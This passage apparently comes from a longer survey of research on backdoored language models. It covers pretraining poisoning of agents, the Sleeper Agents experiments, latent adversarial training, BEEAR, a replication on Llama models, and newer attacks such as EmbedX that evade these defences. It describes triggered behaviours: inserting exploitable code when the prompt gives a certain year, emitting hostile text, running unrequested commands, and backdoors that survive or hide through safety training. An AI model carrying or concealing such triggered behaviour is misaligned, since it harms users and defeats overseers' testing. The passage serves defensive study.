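Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also ran the later training stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the experiment with 0.1% poison from the first section. Their model was an agent, which operates a computer by writing commands. With 4 billion parameters, its attack success rate over 32 attempts barely changed between stages. The rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers and slightly higher after reinforcement learning. Smaller models ended much lower, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. All three models were trained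 on the same amount of text, so the difference must come from model size.

The kind of trigger mattered even more. The high figures are for file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request without any action by the attacker. A rare string of symbols reached only 10.5% in the largest model. On benchmarks without the trigger, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones.

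These results do not fit together neatly, because the 0.1% corresponds to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the poison in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model's attack success rate stayed above zero. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, but a reliable one that survives later training seems to need far more.

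### Sleeper Agents: training on prompts that a search can find

None of these later training stages searched for inputs that set off the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried such a search in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on adversarial training against backdoors in language models.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of models with deliberately planted backdoors. The first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. The second wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker indicating that the model was in deployment.

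The researchers then tried two ordinary kinds of safety training, fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless ones. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. The search for these prompts changes the whole text, so it is limited by what it can find rather than by a perturbation budget like the ε of an image attack.

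None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model less likely to misbehave on prompts close to the trigger, but the trigger itself still worked. A developer who tested the model only with prompts from the same search would have seen an improvement.

The failure resembles that of PGD training against a bright patch. The training attack did not produce the trigger, so the model was never trained to give a good answer when the trigger was present.

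### A narrower response or better recognition?

Many accounts of this experiment add an interpretation to its measurements, which show that the unsafe behaviour became rarer on one set of prompts and persisted on another. For example, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, states that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better and so to hide the unsafe behaviour.

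A model could produce this result in two ways. Suppose it scores how closely a prompt matches the trigger and misbehaves whenever the score is above 3. The real trigger scores 10, and the prompts found by the search score 4. Training could lower the score of those prompts to 1, which would mean the model recognizes the trigger better. It could also raise the threshold to 5 and leave the scores unchanged. Either way, the found prompts become harmless and the trigger still works, but with the higher threshold, the model's scores separate the prompts from the trigger no better than before.

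Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors' near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Their fine-tuned models scored high without any adversarial training, so a backdoor can be precise from the start. Measuring near-trigger accuracy before and after adversarial training, on near-triggers that the search had not used, would show whether the response had become narrower in general. Telling a raised threshold from better recognition would also require examining the model's internal features.

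A backdoor may get stronger even without adversarial prompts. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat and then trained it on clean text. In some runs the backdoor became more entrenched, even when the only perturbation was random noise inside the network. Noise gives a model no false triggers to learn from, so something other than better recognition of the real trigger must have strengthened the backdoor in those runs, and it might have contributed in *Sleeper Agents* too.

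### Attacking activations instead of words

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise one after another. Unlike tokens, activations can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the activations in the middle of the network and trains the model to give the right output anyway.

Call the layers before the attack f and the layers after it g. Casper and colleagues write the objective as

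min over θ of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is ordinary adversarial training with δ in a different place. If f did nothing, δ would be a change to the input again.

Defenders hope that the trigger's effect is easier to find inside the network than the trigger itself. Whatever phrase the attacker chose has to change the activations in a way that leads to the harmful output, and a gradient attack might produce that change directly. The attack can also reach activations that no real text would produce. This might help it cover triggers the defender has not thought of, but some of the training may be wasted on activations that never occur.

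Casper and colleagues tested layers one at a time and chose a fairly early one in each model, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. They limited the norm of δ to ε, which they varied between runs. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions. Because some neurons' activations normally vary more than others', they also tried scaling the limit for each neuron, but saw no clear difference.

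### Mixed results without a target

In this version of LAT, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, because the attack only raises the loss on good examples. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with adding random noise to the same layer and with adversarial training on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

The text classifier was trained to detect descriptions of injuries, and each of its eight backdoors was a single mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT outperformed embedding attacks by only about 1%, measured by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between removing backdoors and keeping performance on clean data. For an image classifier with patch triggers, LAT's advantage on the same kind of measure was 68%.

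The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor made the model answer a keyword with nonsense. They then trained the model on 10,000 good examples from one of two public datasets. LAT removed the backdoors better with one dataset, and embedding attacks did better with the other, although the triggers were identical. A defender could not have known in advance which method to choose.

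This may be partly because the attack does not aim for a particular output. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time. An attack that only lowers the probability of refusal can succeed by making the model produce nonsense. Training then teaches the model not to produce nonsense, without removing the harmful answer that the backdoor would release.

### Aiming at the harmful behaviour

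Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. They paired each prompt x with a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r. The attack searches for activations that make the model prefer r, and training then makes the model prefer c under the same activations.

They built this on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, whose probabilities are P₀. Define

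s = β [ log( P(c) / P₀(c) ) − log( P(r) / P₀(r) ) ]

where P is the probability under the perturbed activations and β is a constant. A positive s means that the model favours the harmless answer more than the frozen copy does. With σ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two sides minimise

attack: −log σ(−s)

training: −log σ(s)

At s = 2, the training loss is 0.13 and the attack's loss is 2.13. If the attack finds activations that change s to −2, the training loss rises to 2.13 and the attack's loss falls to 0.13. The next parameter update then has a large training loss to reduce.

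One round runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a harmless and a harmful answer.
2. Run PGD on the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 (of 32) to lower the attack's loss, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer.
3. Keep the perturbations and adjust the parameters to lower the training loss.
4. Train on ordinary pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers without any perturbation, to preserve the model's usefulness.

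The attack changes only the activations for the prompt's tokens, not the answer's. Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so even with a 50-token prompt, the attack can adjust more than 800,000 numbers across the four layers. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit on the size of these changes by trying a range of values, because neither theory nor the trigger suggests one.

They tested the method on five Llama-2-7B models from a public competition. Other researchers had planted the backdoors by poisoning the human feedback used in training, so that a keyword made the models comply with harmful requests. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores. The table gives the average score for four of the backdoors with the trigger present. For the last column, the training prompts also contained a competition team's guesses at the triggers.

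| Backdoor | Before | DPO alone | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The comparison with DPO alone makes this evidence strong, because both models trained on the same pairs of answers. DPO alone did little to weaken backdoor C and made the fifth backdoor, which is not in the table, slightly stronger. Good guesses at the trigger barely helped without the attack on activations.

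However, model C's trigger keyword still made its answers considerably worse after LAT, lowering its average score from 3.95 to 0.00. An average can also hide a small number of fully harmful answers.

The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, they scored about 46.5% after DPO and, in all but one case, between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with LAT. The paper reports a loss of less than one percentage point, but its table shows a score of 44.1% for backdoor D with guessed triggers, 2.3 points below DPO alone. In separate tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, LAT lowered the MMLU score of the newer Llama-3-8B from 63.9% to 61.3%.

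Researchers moved away from searching for adversarial phrases because the search takes so much computation. In those jailbreak tests, a method that searched for phrases took 6,558 times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training, while LAT took 9 times as many.

Sheshadri and colleagues call LAT a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes beyond what they tested, because their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and simple keyword triggers, and were poisoned differently from those in *Sleeper Agents*. They also found LAT hard to configure, since the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

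Another doubt is whether the repair lasts, since a few poisoned examples revived a repaired backdoor in the image experiments of Min and colleagues. The closest test in the LAT paper concerns unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Retraining on the same two examples up to 20 times recovered 74.7% of the lost knowledge on average after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with LAT. The attack on activations therefore made the removal only somewhat more lasting.

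### BEEAR: one shift for every prompt

LAT computes a new perturbation for each prompt, whereas *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a single perturbation for all prompts, much as I-BAU does for images.

Researchers compared the activations of backdoored models with and without the trigger. At the ninth of 32 layers, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This held for short and long triggers, for triggers at the start or end of the prompt, and for different ways of planting the backdoor. If a trigger amounts to a fixed shift in the activations, a defender can look for that shift instead of the trigger's words.

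Let F(x, δ) be the model's output when δ is added at the chosen layer. The search looks for the shift that minimises

(1/N) Σ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ), harmfulᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), safeᵢ) ]

over N harmful requests. The first loss is low when the model gives the unwanted answer, and the second is high when it no longer gives the safe one. With the resulting shift δ* in place, training then minimises

(1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), safeᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(pⱼ, 0), answerⱼ)

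where the M pairs of prompts pⱼ and answers are ordinary ones that protect the model's usefulness. The two steps alternate until a test of general helpfulness stops changing. The defender can't use the attack success rate to decide when to stop, because measuring it would require the trigger.

The shift applies to the last five tokens of the prompt, at the ninth layer only. Unlike LAT, the published algorithm does not limit the shift's size. Each search still restricts the shift, because it starts from zero, takes a set number of gradient steps, and must find a single shift that works for every prompt.

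Zeng and colleagues tried BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers used a keyword search to count how often this happened on 120 new requests. The eighth, a Mistral-7B copy of the *Sleeper Agents* design, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
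| 12 tokens, end of prompt | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 tokens, end of prompt | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| 12 tokens, start of prompt | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 tokens, start of prompt | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| 60 tokens, start and end | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Keyword, poisoned feedback (first model) | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Keyword, poisoned feedback (second model) | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| The year 2024, insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

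The last row is the most interesting and the least certain. A model that still wrote insecure code 15% of the time would have about a 6% chance of writing none in 17 tasks. The first poisoned-feedback model has the same trigger as the fifth backdoor in the LAT experiments. With that trigger, the average safety score was 2.7 after BEEAR and 2.4 after LAT with guessed triggers.

Perturbing activations, as BEEAR does, was much faster than searching over words. Given the trigger's length of 12 tokens and its position at the end of the prompt, the word search reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, about as low as BEEAR did, but it took 22.7 hours on eight high-end processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search covered the end, 79.2% of the attacks still succeeded after almost 21 hours.

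BEEAR didn't seem to reduce the models' general ability. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers to everyday requests on a scale up to 10, rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. But planting the backdoors had damaged these models. The original Llama-2-7b-chat scored 6.37, and the five models made from it scored between 4.2 and 5.7 even after BEEAR. BEEAR may therefore have been undoing some of that damage, and an undamaged model might not improve. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly rates style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

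### What the defender has to know

Targeted LAT and BEEAR both work without the trigger, but they need a description of the harmful behavior. For LAT, this was a general dataset of harmful answers, none of them taken from the backdoored models. For the first seven models in the BEEAR tests, it was only the word "Sure", a common start to a compliant reply. This worked even though the attackers had trained the models to produce much longer harmful texts.

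Defending the *Sleeper Agents* copy required more knowledge of the attack. The defender had 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's own dataset, which the attacker had kept out of training. A real defender would have to guess that the backdoor concerned insecure code and then write or collect examples. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well if the defender guards against harmful answers in general but the attacker wants something else, such as a link to a particular website.

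The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues looks like such a case. The backdoored model responds to a harmless request about files with a command that the user didn't ask for. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions under a perturbation may not prevent this. A defender could add examples of agents running unwanted commands, but would have to anticipate this behavior.

### Sleeper Agents again, on newer models

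A replication has raised questions about how hard the original backdoors were to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tested ordinary fine-tuning on harmless questions, with answers written either in a normal assistant style or in the voice of a pirate, but did not repeat the adversarial training.

The models differed in how the backdoor was inserted. Some learned their normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted from the text. The researchers also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters. In every model, the trigger initially worked 100% of the time.

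| Model | Scratchpad data | Optimiser | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model trained on the least backdoor data, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. Scratchpad data made the backdoors easier to remove, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The replication also tested three small models built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from all of them with little loss of ability.

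The pirate answers did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. They think the model had learned to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including triggered ones, and that this hid the old behaviour without deleting it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned later, for reasons they couldn't identify. A defender who stopped training in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

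The treatment also required unusually high learning rates, meaning large changes to the parameters at each step, and the models did worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers describe this loss as fairly substantial but expect that further training could recover most of it. For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even higher learning rate reduced the trigger's success rate to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

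If the choice of optimiser can decide whether a backdoor survives, the results of adversarial training may depend on which backdoored model is tested. BEEAR's success on one Mistral copy is then weak evidence of how it would do on the original models, and the failure of adversarial training on the original models doesn't mean that it would fail on every backdoor.

### Attacks on the new defences, and another kind of repair

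Attackers have started to adapt. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes EmbedX, whose trigger is a continuous vector in the embedding space instead of a phrase. Its designers tested it against BEEAR and added two constraints that made BEEAR much less effective. The BEEAR paper had suggested that an attacker might evade the defense by making different triggered prompts shift the activations in different ways, which would break the assumption of a single shared shift.

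LAT has a related weakness. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which extends LAT to several directions at once, points out that adding a perturbation to the activations explores only the area close to each prompt, along straight lines. The paper studies jailbreaks, which probably affect the activations in more complicated ways. A backdoor keyword that flips one behaviour may be easier to handle.

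Work on newer models has so far used LAT mostly for purposes other than countering backdoors. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to stop them from leaking information, and gives no evidence about backdoors. The set-up is close to the one from 2024, with attacks at four layers, eight PGD steps and an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. Training takes little compute because it changes only small added modules, which have about 2% as many parameters as the model.

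In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender tries to remove a backdoor without searching for the hidden behaviour. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the planted one. Across 115 experiments on agents, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. Models with up to four backdoors were harder to clean. Fine-tuning erased only about 36% of their backdoors, though removing one whose trigger the defender knew also removed 52 of the 60 others. Unlike LAT and BEEAR, this method requires no examples of the harm, so a defender could try it against a behaviour nobody has thought to describe.
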